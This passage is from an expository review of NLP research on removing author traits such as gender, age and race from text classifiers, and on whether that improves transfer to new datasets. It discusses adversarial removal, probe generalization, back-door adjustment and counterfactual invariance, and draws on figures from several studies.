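Rating performance barely changed. Li and colleagues call this surprising, since privacy methods that add noise usually reduce accuracy, but it is about what we would expect from the worked example. The adversaries were not given the ratings, so training pushed the representations towards marginal independence, which reduces accuracy only if groups have very different ratings. Hovy found that ratings on Trustpilot differed little between men and women, or between younger and older reviewers.

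The experiment therefore supports the claim that a developer can protect reviewers' privacy by hiding much of what a classifier's representation reveals about them, without making its predicted ratings less accurate. It doesn't show whether hiding these traits improves transfer, because the training and test reviews were random samples from the same source, so any link between country and rating was equally useful in both. To test transfer, Li and colleagues would have had to run the two classifiers on reviews from another website, where customers of each sex, age or country might rate differently.

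The abstract describes both tasks and the out-of-domain gains in one sentence, so a reader could easily credit the rating classifier with a gain that only the tagger achieved. Li and colleagues measured leakage but not transfer for the rating classifier. They did measure transfer for the tagger, but did not report whether a classifier could still identify the author's sex or age. The narrower accuracy gap between age groups is at best indirect evidence that age information was removed, since a tagger can become equally accurate for two groups while still distinguishing them.

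### Did hiding sex and age cause the tagging gain?

The removed attributes were sex and age, but the new data differed from the training data mainly in dialect and genre. AAVE tweets contain words, spellings and constructions that are rare or absent in the tagger's training data. The transfer argument can explain the gain only if the baseline relied on links between the author's sex or age and the correct tags.

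Such links exist, but they are weak. For example, "one" can be a numeral or a pronoun. Johannsen and colleagues found that men used 32% more numerals on Trustpilot and women used 11% more pronouns. If those differences applied to "one", the odds of a numeral would be about 1.5 times as high for a man. Where the context gave a 45% chance of a numeral for a woman, the chance for a man would be about 55%. Knowing the author's sex would change the tag only in such near-ties. A gain of 6.8 points on lyrics means tagging about one more word in fifteen correctly, which is hard to explain by such weak links.

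Age is a more plausible explanation. The baseline tagger was least accurate on reviews by people under 35, and removing the traits improved accuracy most for that group. If younger reviewers write more informally, a tagger that treats their sentences more like everyone else's might also be more accurate on tweets and lyrics. Li and colleagues could have tested this by training separate taggers with only the age adversary and only the sex adversary, as they did for ratings, but they report only the tagger with both.

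They suggest that the gains on Trustpilot may instead have come from a regularising effect, with the adversarial loss reducing overfitting. Barrett and colleagues later made a similar remark about adversarial removal. The explanation is plausible because a network with 300 numbers per word can easily memorise peculiarities of a training set of 480 sentences.

The in-domain gain suggests the same conclusion, because removing author traits can raise accuracy on data like the training data only if the baseline was poorly trained. Whatever corrected the poor training could also have raised accuracy on AAVE, even if the tagger had never used sex or age.

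*Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that taggers also benefit from training disturbances that have nothing to do with authors. Its method is "adversarial" in that it slightly alters the word vectors during training in the direction that most increases the tagger's loss; it doesn't use a second classifier. The taggers consistently outperformed the baseline on English newswire and in experiments on 27 languages, which the paper attributes to regularisation. This makes it credible that gradient reversal also has a general regularising effect, but does not establish it.

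In the rating experiment too, adversarial training may have removed some information indiscriminately. The age adversary reduced the accuracy of identifying the reviewer's country from 53.4% to 41.0%, and the sex adversary reduced it to 42.7%, though neither was trained to hide country. The effect is not uniform, however, since the country adversary left sex almost as easy to identify as before (66.8% against 66.9%). Li and colleagues suggest that the attributes are related, as they would be if the reviewers from some countries were older.

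### The missing control

The control described earlier, an adversary that predicts randomly assigned labels, could distinguish between these explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report one. They could have shuffled the sex and age labels among the sentences while keeping the same adversaries and weight. An adversary can predict shuffled labels only by memorising sentences, so the encoder would learn to make memorisation harder, which would regularise the model without targeting any protected attribute.

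Shuffled attribute labels might be too weak a control, because an adversary that can't learn to predict them gives the encoder little to train against. A second control could remove an attribute that is easy to predict but irrelevant to fairness, such as whether the sentence is longer than average. Better transfer could be attributed to the choice of protected attributes only if removing them improved transfer more than either control did.

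The comparison also needs repeated runs. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) report in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* that adversarial methods are often unstable to train and only partly reduce bias. Baldwin and Cohn had also worked on the 2018 experiments. Those results have no error bars, and it is unclear from the description of the AAVE test whether the figures are averages over the ten cross-validation models or come from one of them. A consistent gain on three kinds of text makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same two taggers may have produced all three results.

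### Whether both taggers had the same pre-training

The comparison is fair only if the two taggers had the same training data. Li and colleagues write that they used the Web English Treebank for "pre-training the tagging model", but they do not say whether they did this for both taggers. On a conference poster, they describe the baseline as an LSTM "trained on Web English Treebank" and do not mention further training on Trustpilot.

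The treebank has no labels for author sex or age, so the adversaries could learn only from the Trustpilot sentences. If the baseline had been trained only on the treebank, the tagger with removal would have had 480 extra training sentences, and these alone might explain its advantage on Trustpilot and some of its advantage on AAVE.

Both taggers were probably trained on both kinds of data. The paper describes training the taggers with and without the adversarial loss, and it uses the same ten-round procedure for evaluation. The baseline's score also supports this reading, since the 2018 baseline tagged about 91% of the Trustpilot words correctly, compared with 83.6% for a later tagger trained only on the treebank. The later network was smaller, with 50 numbers per word instead of 300, so this comparison is only suggestive.

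### Attempts to repeat the results

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained that later tagger in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* to find out whether the adversary could learn from different texts than the tagger. The tagger learned from 13,500 treebank sentences, while the adversary learned to predict age from a pool of 156,500 untagged Trustpilot reviews. They then tested the tagger on the 600 tagged Trustpilot sentences. This also tests transfer to a new dataset, but it is easier than the AAVE test because web text and reviews are fairly similar and the adversary had already been trained on reviews.

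Without removal, accuracy was 83.60% and the gap between age groups was 1.74 points. Han and colleagues tried four ways of choosing reviews for the adversary and many values of λ. For each way of choosing, the five most accurate models had a median accuracy between 83.86% and 84.18%. The five with the smallest age gaps had a median accuracy between 83.53% and 83.89%, and the gap was still at least 1.57 points.

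These changes are much smaller than the ones from 2018, and they may still be overstated. Han and colleagues selected the best models by their scores on the test set, so some of the apparent gain could be luck. They also searched values of λ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸, at least 100,000 times smaller than the original 0.001. Such small values put little pressure on the encoder, so the experiment is a weak test of removal. It does show that the large gain is not easy to obtain from the same kind of tagger, even for two of the original researchers.

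Beigi, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *I Am Not What I Write*, applied the 2018 adversaries to both Trustpilot tasks with a different encoder. On in-domain tests, tagging accuracy went from 89.13% to 89.01%, and rating accuracy fell from 74.93% to 71.65%. These results did not reproduce the earlier in-domain gain in tagging or the earlier finding that removal does not reduce rating accuracy.

Beigi and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the representation without using any information about the author. Tagging accuracy rose to 89.82%, higher than with the adversaries. This is the closest these experiments come to the missing control, and taken at face value it favours regularisation as the explanation. But the stated amount of noise is hard to believe. The representation contains 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and the formula adds noise with an average size of 1,280 to each. No tagger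 could identify parts of speech with that much noise, so either the real noise was much smaller or it did not reach the part of the model that chose the tags.

Their own method combined noise with adversaries and a component that protected the main task. It raised tagging accuracy to 92.57%, and they attribute the gain to removing bias about age and gender. This is the best evidence from a later experiment that hiding the author's traits helps a tagger. But the method differs from noise alone in several ways, so the gain could also come from the component that protects tagging. A version that hid only gender reached 93.61%, even though it left age slightly easier to predict, so removing more information about the author did not always make tagging more accurate.

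In *You Are What You Write*, Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022) replaced the older encoders used for the rating task with pre-trained language models. On English reviews, moving from simple word vectors to BERT raised rating accuracy from 64.6% to 68.0%, but it also raised the accuracy of identifying the reviewer's gender from 74.9% to 78.8%. Among the models they tested, larger ones revealed more about reviewers. They also compared gradient reversal with several other privacy methods, and made the test harder by choosing test reviews that resembled one another instead of drawing them at random. All the reviews came from Trustpilot, so the study doesn't show whether the results transfer to another source.

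### Adding author traits instead of removing them

Li and colleagues treated author traits as a distraction, but three years earlier Hovy had found them useful on reviews from the same website. He built one classifier for men and one for women, each using word vectors trained only on that group's reviews, so a word that the two groups use differently could have two vectors. At test time, he used each reviewer's known gender to choose the classifier. The ratings were balanced, so the classifiers could not gain from differences in how generously people rate.

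The improvements were small. Using the reviewer's age group raised average F1 for sentiment from 55.89 to 56.44, about twice the gain from using gender. For identifying the topic of a review, gender raised F1 from 55.95 to 56.43, while age made almost no difference. Eight of the 30 comparisons across countries and tasks showed a statistically significant improvement. In another, which used age group to identify the topics of German reviews, the classifier without demographic information was significantly better.

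The two findings are compatible. Hovy tested on the same source as the training data, where more information about the author can only help a well-trained classifier. His result still points to a risk in removing that information. If women and men use the same word to express different degrees of satisfaction, a classifier that can't tell which group the author belongs to will misclassify some reviews on every website, including new ones. Whether that loss outweighs the benefit of ignoring misleading correlations depends on the data, and neither experiment measured both effects.

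In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification*, Hung, Lauscher, Hovy and colleagues (2022) re-examined Hovy's result with transformers. They took multilingual BERT, pretrained on text in 104 languages, and trained it further on Trustpilot reviews to fill in hidden words and predict the reviewer's gender or age group. They then fine-tuned it to classify sentiment and topic. One comparison model was trained on the extra reviews without information about the reviewers.

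This table gives average F1 for sentiment across the five countries. "Single-language" means a BERT model for each country's language processed that country's reviews.

| Extra training before fine-tuning | Gender data, multilingual | Gender data, single-language | Age data, multilingual | Age data, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 68.5 | 60.2 | 61.2 |
| Reviews only | 68.0 | 68.7 | 60.5 | 62.9 |
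| Reviews and author trait, predicted from whole review | 68.1 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| Reviews and author trait, predicted from hidden words | 68.6 | 69.2 | 60.5 | 61.8 |

The best multilingual model gained 1.6 points after training on gender, but a model given only extra training on reviews gained 1.0. Without that comparison, in the second row, the results would seem to confirm Hovy's. In the single-language models, the remaining advantage of training on gender was not statistically significant, and training on age did worse than training on reviews alone. Hung and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from learning the languages and the style of reviews.

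The reviews-only model is a control, as a tagger with shuffled labels would have been in the 2018 experiment. It had the same extra training without the demographic signal, and it produced most of the improvement that had seemed to come from that signal. This doesn't prove that removing attributes would give the same result, but it shows that a general benefit of training can easily be mistaken for an effect of the attribute.

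The extra training barely improved the models' ability to predict gender, and plots of their representations showed no separation between men and women. The method may therefore have failed to teach the models anything about gender, in which case this null result is weak evidence about whether such knowledge would be useful. Hung and colleagues also ran a regression over all their experiments and concluded from it that adapting to gender generally helps while adapting to age does not, which is somewhat more favourable than their overall verdict.

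For American and British reviews, they also tried replacing the Trustpilot text in the extra training with social media posts whose authors' gender was known. Sentiment F1 fell by an average of 1.0 point for the model that learned about gender and 0.8 for the model that only learned to fill in words. Learning about gender from the posts evidently did not make up for the difference in style between posts and reviews.

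Newer research has moved towards the traits of people other than the author. *Gen-Z* (2023) adds personal details to the label descriptions that a language model uses to classify texts without task-specific training. This improved predictions of whether a Reddit comment empowers its addressee and of how polite a text seems. The addressee's gender mattered most for the first task, and the age of the person judging the text mattered most for the second. In hate speech detection, *When Does Demographic Information Help* (2026) trains a classifier on text alone, then freezes it and trains a small add-on that uses the annotators' demographics to correct its predictions. The training gives extra weight to comments whose text leaves the classifier uncertain.

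In tasks such as rating politeness, the label depends partly on who is reading. If older and younger annotators disagree about what is polite, removing age would discard information the classifier needs. A part-of-speech tag doesn't depend on who wrote or reads the text, so "likes" in the bath oil review is a verb for everyone. Tagging is therefore a favourable case for removal, and success there is weak evidence that removal will work in tasks where people's judgments differ.

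## Whether author gender and age found in one set of tweets can be found in others

In their rating experiment, Li and colleagues judged removal by the adversaries' accuracy, which can make removal look more complete than it is. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets in the same year. They trained encoders until the adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but could still predict race, gender and age from the resulting representations. A year later, Barrett and colleagues applied the gender and age probes to texts from other sources, where most of the probes did little better than guessing. Removing a trace of gender that exists in only one set of tweets may therefore do nothing about gender in the next dataset.

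### Race, gender and age after removal

Elazar and Goldberg chose two tasks whose labels they could generate automatically. In the sentiment task, a classifier predicts whether the emoji deleted from a tweet was positive or negative. In the mention task, it predicts whether a tweet named another user before such names were deleted.

The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets that other researchers had labeled automatically from each author's location and the words in the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg treated tweets in African-American English as written by black authors and tweets in Standard American English as written by white authors, so "race" here is close to dialect. They used a second collection for gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), with up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people whose LinkedIn profiles annotators had looked up.

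They balanced both the task labels and the attributes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time and knowing an author's race would not help predict sentiment. The encoder was an LSTM, and its vector after the last word was the representation. The probe had the same design as the adversary.

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy without removal | Task accuracy with removal | Probe accuracy without removal | Probe accuracy with removal |
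|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended up near 50% in all four cases. For race in the sentiment task, it was 49.0%, while the probe reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on 166,000 others that were not used in the adversarial training. Removal reduced leakage only slightly for gender, from 10.1 to 8.5 points, and for age, from 9.4 to 7.3, while task accuracy fell by about two points.

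One possible explanation was that the encoder had learned to hide race only in the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training probes on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The probes still beat chance, so the encoder had not fully hidden race even in its training tweets. Rare words may be part of the reason, because adversarial training has few chances to neutralise them. Tweets for which the probes consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes were guessing.

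Stronger adversaries helped only up to a point. Using five adversaries at once cut the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but it also cut sentiment accuracy to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn the task.

Elazar and Goldberg also made race correlate with sentiment by drawing 80% of the tweets with one sentiment from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment from the other group. Without an adversary to remove race, sentiment accuracy rose from 67.4% to 79.5%, presumably because race had become a good clue to the label. With the adversary, accuracy was 76.8%, and a probe still identified race 60.6% of the time. Accuracy should have dropped back to about 67% if the adversary had stopped the classifier from using race, so the classifier was probably still using it and would have made more errors on tweets where race and sentiment were unrelated.

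### The same probes on other texts

Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments for gender and age. They held back 10,000 of the original tweets, written by people who did not appear in the training data, and trained the probes on the rest. Then they applied the probes, without retraining, to texts from other sources, including 49,600 tweets by 100 other people, 6,400 tweets from a crowdsourced dataset, and blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts from an earlier author-profiling competition. Each set was balanced for the attribute, so chance accuracy was again 50%.

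| Test texts | Age, without removal | Age, with removal | Gender, without removal | Gender, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, held back | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Original tweets, shuffled attribute labels | 50.1% | 50.3% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Tweets by 100 other people | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Crowdsourced tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
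| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Social media posts | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Without removal, the age probe's score fell from 67.9% to between 50% and 51% on every other source, and the gender probe's score fell from 56.8% to between 50% and 52%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the 2018 probes had relied on correlations specific to one collection of tweets. Because this was true even without removal, they argued that the encoder had never been biased in a way that would affect its decisions on new texts.

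The row for shuffled labels adds little to this, because a probe trained on the real labels has to score about 50% on shuffled test labels, whatever it has learned. The row would be more informative only if the probe had also been trained on shuffled labels.

The starting figure of 67.9% may also be too high. Elazar and Goldberg reached only 64.8% when they trained an encoder directly to predict age from these tweets, and age should not be easier to predict from an encoder trained to detect mentions. Each person contributed up to 1,000 tweets, so the 10,000 held-out tweets could have come from as few as ten people, who may have been unusually easy to classify.

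Age in blogs is the clearest exception to the general pattern. After removal, the probe was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% before removal and 53.5% on the tweets it was built for. The effect was similar but weaker for gender in tweets by 100 other people, where removal raised the probe's accuracy from 50.9% to 52.6%. About two-thirds of the gender leakage on the original tweets therefore carried over.

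Barrett and colleagues suggest that the adversary acted only as a regulariser for these tweets. That could happen if it suppressed the strongest clues, which were specific to the original collection, and the probe then relied on weaker clues that also appear in other texts. The results could also be due to chance in who wrote the new texts, since 49,600 tweets by 100 people are much weaker evidence than the same number by 49,600 people. But if the blog result is real, age was easier to detect in the model that was supposed to hide it.

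In another test, 28 people guessed whether a man or a woman had written the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently. On a scale from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman), tweets chosen with the baseline's probes averaged 4.68 if a man had written them and 5.69 if a woman had, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was small, but the result fits the idea that the probes were using something other than the cues people associate with gender.

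### Prevalent, sample-specific and accidental correlations

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a feature of a text can go together with a protected attribute:

- A *prevalent* correlation holds in most contexts. Phrases such as "as a mother" or "as a guy" indicate gender almost anywhere.
- A *sample-specific* correlation holds within one source or subject. The word "bling" might go with one age range in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films.
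- An *accidental* correlation appears in a finite dataset although the feature has nothing to do with the attribute.

Removal should affect transfer differently in each case. If an encoder hides prevalent clues, the classifier also loses access to gender on new data, which helps when the link between gender and the label has changed, as in the earlier worked example. Hiding the age signal in "bling" may stop a classifier from misjudging film reviews that contain the word, but it does not teach the encoder to hide whatever indicates age in film reviews. Hiding an accidental correlation only removes noise, which might improve accuracy slightly.

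The paper sometimes calls the leakage in the 2018 experiments sample-specific and sometimes accidental. For age, "sample-specific" fits better, because the baseline's probe did well on tweets by people who were not in its training data. An accidental correlation would not explain that unless those few people happened to fit it. The clues to age were probably typical of that collection of tweets, such as the subjects the younger and older people in it tweeted about.

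Barrett and colleagues did not test race, so their criticism does not undermine the strongest of the 2018 results, which was for race. The 2018 race probe worked on new tweets from the same corpus, and the tweets it classified consistently included "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". Spellings and constructions like these belong to a dialect, so they should also appear in other collections.

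This result weakens one explanation of the tagging gains that Li and colleagues reported on African-American Vernacular English. If an encoder trained on about 150,000 tweets mostly learned traces of gender and age specific to those tweets, a tagger trained on 480 review sentences could easily have learned traces specific to its own training data. Hiding such traces would probably not improve the tagger on song lyrics, except by reducing overfitting.

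### Why a probe can fail when the information is there

The main objection to the 2019 conclusion is that a probe can fail on new texts even if their representations still reveal the attribute. Suppose people under 35 write 70% of the accessory reviews that contain "bling", but only 30% of the film reviews that contain it. A probe trained on accessory reviews predicts "under 35" whenever the word appears, so it is right 70% of the time on those reviews and 30% of the time on film reviews. A probe trained on film reviews would predict the opposite and be right 70% of the time on them. If half of a probe's clues reverse on the new texts and the other half stay the same, its average accuracy there is 50%, the same as if the representation contained nothing about age.

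Garg gives an extreme example of such a reversal. A simple classifier learned to label statements that one number is larger than another as true or false, using only their wording. On statements that one number is smaller than another, its accuracy was 0%, because every clue it had learned now indicated the wrong answer. The same kind of classifier was 97% accurate when trained on those statements instead.

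A probe can also be less accurate on new texts because they contain fewer clues to the author's gender or age. Garg trained classifiers to predict gender from wording, using conversations in which GPT-3.5 played users of a given gender. Accuracy was 95% on other GPT-3.5 conversations and 76% when Llama-2-Chat played the users. A classifier trained on the Llama-2-Chat conversations reached only 77% on them, so about one point of the drop came from training on GPT-3.5 conversations instead. The rest arose because gender was harder to predict from the Llama-2-Chat conversations.

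Barrett and colleagues did not train new probes on the blogs, reviews and posts, although they had the gender and age labels to do so. If new probes had also scored about 50%, the representations of those texts would probably have held little information about gender or age. If they had scored 60%, the representations would still have held information about the attribute, but in a different form.

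A retrained probe is appropriate for encoder transfer, because the new final layer can learn to use anything the probe can detect. A fixed probe may be fairer for dataset transfer, but the classifier may still treat the groups differently if that probe fails. If a classifier gives extra stars to any review containing "bling", it favours younger people in accessory reviews and older people in film reviews. The probes' results therefore do not establish that sample-specific leakage "would therefore not bias the decisions" on new data.

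### Probes in newer models

Probes trained on the representations of modern encoders can also fail to generalize across datasets. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well people write in a language they are learning. They used seven embedding models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and essays from nine collections in seven languages. Proficiency is not one of the protected attributes discussed so far, but it is a trait of the writer, and each collection has its own essay topics and mix of proficiency levels.

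Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan measured agreement with the official levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger errors counting for more. The probes averaged 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same nine collections, and 0.379 when they were trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Training on eight varied collections was therefore not enough for the probes to learn a general signal. This is a harder test than moving between sets of English texts, because the collections also differ in language and in how raters assigned the levels.

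Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied real chatbot conversations in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* and never put the same person in both the training and test data. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The best F1 scores were around 70 out of 100 with two equally common groups and around 40 with all groups.

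The topics people discuss in such data partly reveal which group they belong to. In one of the two datasets, younger users discussed job searches more often, and women discussed recipes and holiday planning more often. These correlations are sample-specific in the sense of the 2019 paper, since they depend on what people were using the chatbot for. Topic also affected the models' output more than group did. When asked what salary to request, Gemma gave answers that differed by an average of $1,678 between users from the same group who had discussed different topics, and by $1,681 between users who differed in both group and topic. Between users who had discussed the same topic, the average difference was $1,494 if they were from the same group and $1,508 if they were from different groups.

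Some probes do carry over to new data. Garg cites published probes that were trained to separate true from false statements about the sizes of numbers and then scored 97% on statements about Spanish translations, where a classifier using only the wording scored 49%. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error usually also work on others, although they are more accurate on the kind they were trained on. A fixed probe can evidently detect a property that a model represents in a general way. The near-chance results for gender and age are therefore some evidence that the 2018 encoders did not represent those attributes generally, though they don't rule out that the encoders did.

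### Whether the classifier uses what the probe finds

Kumar and colleagues also objected that Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 paper counted any remaining leakage as a failure of removal, even though the final layer might not have used the leaked information. Task features can also inflate a probe's score. When Kumar and colleagues probed their single-group classifiers, accuracy was about 50% if the attribute and the task label were unrelated in the probe's data, and rose as the two became more strongly related. The tweets in the 2018 paper were balanced, which rules out this error, but the final layer may still not have used the leaked information.

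They propose measuring use instead, through accuracy on the examples that break the usual link between attribute and label:

spuriousness score = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on these examples ÷ accuracy of a classifier that does not use the attribute)|

If a classifier gets 60% of these examples right and one that doesn't use the attribute gets 80%, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means the classifier does no worse than the one that doesn't use the attribute.

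This measure is closer to a test of transfer than a probe is, because a dataset in which the link had completely reversed would contain only such examples. Kumar and colleagues applied it to samples of 10,000 tweets from the same two collections, with RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, as the encoder. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score for race in the sentiment task or for gender in the mention task.

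Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper measured task accuracy on a new dataset, with or without removal. The blogs, reviews and posts had no labels for the mention task, but the two new sets of tweets did, so Barrett and colleagues could have compared the accuracy of both mention classifiers on those tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained sentiment classifiers with the 80% link and could likewise have tested them on their balanced tweets, where using race would no longer have helped.

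## Sentiment and comment classifiers tested after the group-label link changes

Other researchers have measured a classifier's accuracy after the link between attribute and label changes, which Elazar and Goldberg did not do. They select training texts in which an attribute is correlated with the label, and test texts in which that correlation is weaker or reversed. They then compare an ordinary classifier with one designed not to rely on the attribute.

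These experiments test the transfer argument directly, because the link between group and label is almost the only thing that changes. But the training and test texts usually come from one collection, so a good result doesn't guarantee the same on a dataset that someone else collected and labeled. Most of the methods also leave the attribute in the representation and change only how the classifier uses it.

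### Predicting a Twitter user's city

In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to predict from users' tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confound. They inferred gender from first names and chose 6,000 users, with equal numbers of each combination of city and gender. Without changing any user's label, they drew training and test sets from this group in which the share of men who lived in New York ranged from 10% to 90%. The overall shares of men and of New Yorkers stayed the same, so when 90% of the men lived in New York, 90% of the women lived in Los Angeles.

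The baseline was logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights in a text. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the group-label link in the test data became less like the one in the training data. The model had learned to use words such as "makeup" and "leggings" to predict where someone lived.

Landeiro and Culotta's remedy was *back-door adjustment*, which comes from the study of cause and effect. During training, the classifier sees each user's gender as well as the words. At prediction time it doesn't know the gender, so it makes one prediction for a man and one for a woman and averages them:

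p(city | text) = p(city | text, man) × p(man) + p(city | text, woman) × p(woman)

Suppose 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data live in New York, and a new user's tweets contain no clue to the city. The classifier gives New York a 90% chance if the user is a man and 10% if the user is a woman. With equal numbers of men and women, the average is 50%, even if the user often tweets about makeup, which the baseline would treat as a sign of Los Angeles.

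The adjustment works only if the classifier attributes the link to the gender input and not to words like "makeup". Training discourages large weights, so Landeiro and Culotta entered gender as 10 instead of 1, which gives a small weight a large effect. The weights of gender-related words then moved close to zero, while place words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight. The adjustment also corrected the weights of some words that were associated with one city in the whole dataset but with the other among men and women separately.

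With the stronger setting, accuracy was about 20 points above the baseline where the link had changed most and at most about 2 points below it where the link had not changed. A much simpler method, discarding training examples until every combination of city and gender was equally common, did about as well on the largest shifts. But in a second task, predicting the sentiment of film reviews with the horror genre as the confound, its accuracy was about ten points lower than that of the other methods. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the data left little to train on.

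### How this differs from removal

Back-door adjustment uses the attribute during training and doesn't try to hide it. The classifier's input is a list of the words in each text, which stays the same, so a probe could predict gender from it as well as it could without the adjustment. The improvement supports the claim that a classifier transfers better if it doesn't rely on a misleading attribute, but it doesn't show that deleting the attribute from a learned representation would have the same effect.

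Landeiro and Culotta wanted accurate predictions when the link between group and label changed. They did not want predictions to be distributed equally across groups, since they expected outcomes such as health to vary between groups.

Like most removal methods, this one requires each training author's attribute. In a test on the Twitter data, the adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 when the gender labels were correct, but it lost much of the gain as Landeiro and Culotta replaced more of the labels with wrong ones. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) develops versions for cases where a separate classifier must predict the attribute.

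### When adjusting for gender did not help

The 2018 paper includes an experiment much closer to Li and colleagues' rating task. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, with two confounds, the reviewer's gender and whether the business served food or drink. The adjusted classifier's F1 was up to 20% higher than the baseline's where the link between business type and sentiment had changed, but slightly lower where the link between gender and sentiment had changed.

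They suggest two reasons. The baseline already reached an F1 of 0.95 when no link changed, so the reviews contained strong and consistent clues to sentiment. The reviews also revealed little about gender, since a classifier trained to predict it reached an F1 of only 0.64. Using gender would therefore have been difficult for the baseline and would have helped it little. In the earlier 80/20 example, gender was easy to detect and more reliable than the wording, but neither was true on Yelp. The extra gender input may have given the classifier something to overfit.

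People's tweets are more personal than their restaurant reviews, which may explain why gender caused errors in the city classifier but not in this one. In a test on clinical notes from several institutions, *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) found that backdoor adjustment generally helped when the link between institution and label changed. The effect depended on the direction of the change and on whether the text was represented as lists of words or as vectors from a pretrained encoder.

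### Which kind of independence fits the data

A developer who constrains a classifier's output instead of averaging over the attribute has to choose between marginal and conditional independence. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right choice depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

They begin with a requirement on individual texts. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute if changing the attribute, and nothing else, would never change the prediction:

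f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here X(z) is the text that would have been written if the attribute had been z. If the attribute is gender, X(z) and X(z′) are the reviews that the same customer would have written as a woman and as a man. Nobody can observe both, so Veitch and colleagues derive properties that a counterfactually invariant classifier must have on observed data.

A film reviewer's opinion, expressed as a star rating, comes before the text and shapes it. Suppose the attribute is the film's genre and fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. A classifier that uses only praise can then satisfy conditional independence but not marginal independence, like the earlier classifier that used only wording.

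Now suppose the task is to predict whether readers will vote a review helpful, and the attribute is the review's sentiment. Here the text comes first and the votes follow. Suppose people interested in books write more positive reviews and also vote more generously, while detailed reviews get more votes whatever their sentiment. If detail is equally common in positive and negative reviews, a classifier that uses only detail satisfies marginal independence. It doesn't satisfy conditional independence, because detail and sentiment are linked among helpful reviews. A helpful review with little detail probably got its votes from people interested in books, so it is more likely to be positive.

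In the second case, where the text causes the label, conditional independence becomes the right condition if the link comes from data selection rather than from a common cause such as an interest in books. This assumes that, once the attribute is known, the label depends only on parts of the text that the attribute does not affect. Most of the experiments here create their links by selection.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, among counterfactually invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss on new data if only the non-causal link between attribute and label changes. The causal relationships and the overall share of each label must stay the same. When the text causes the label, the result requires some further assumptions. Makar and D'Amour later derived related guarantees for conditional independence.

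The best invariant classifier is not always the best classifier overall. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers on every website find helpful. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment can't use the detail that enthusiasm produced, even though that detail would help predict helpfulness on any website.

### Training with the right and the wrong penalty

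To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to minimize:

classification loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures the distance between two sets of predictions by their *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. To encourage marginal independence, it compares all the examples in one group with all those in the other:

marginal penalty = MMD(group 0, group 1)

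To encourage conditional independence, it makes the comparison separately for each label:

conditional penalty = MMD(group 0 with label 0, group 1 with label 0) + MMD(group 0 with label 1, group 1 with label 1)

The penalty applies to the predicted probabilities, not the representation, so a probe could still recover the attribute from an encoder that satisfies the penalty. Veitch and colleagues note that an adversary could enforce the same conditions. Neither condition guarantees counterfactual invariance, because two groups can have the same distribution of predictions even if changing the attribute would alter the prediction for individual texts.

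Three of the four tests used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In the first, classifiers predicted whether a review had a high or low rating, and the attribute was artificial. Veitch and colleagues added one of two meaningless endings to the words "and" and "the", and selected reviews so that the ending matched the rating only 30% of the time. They could then swap the endings and count how many predictions changed.

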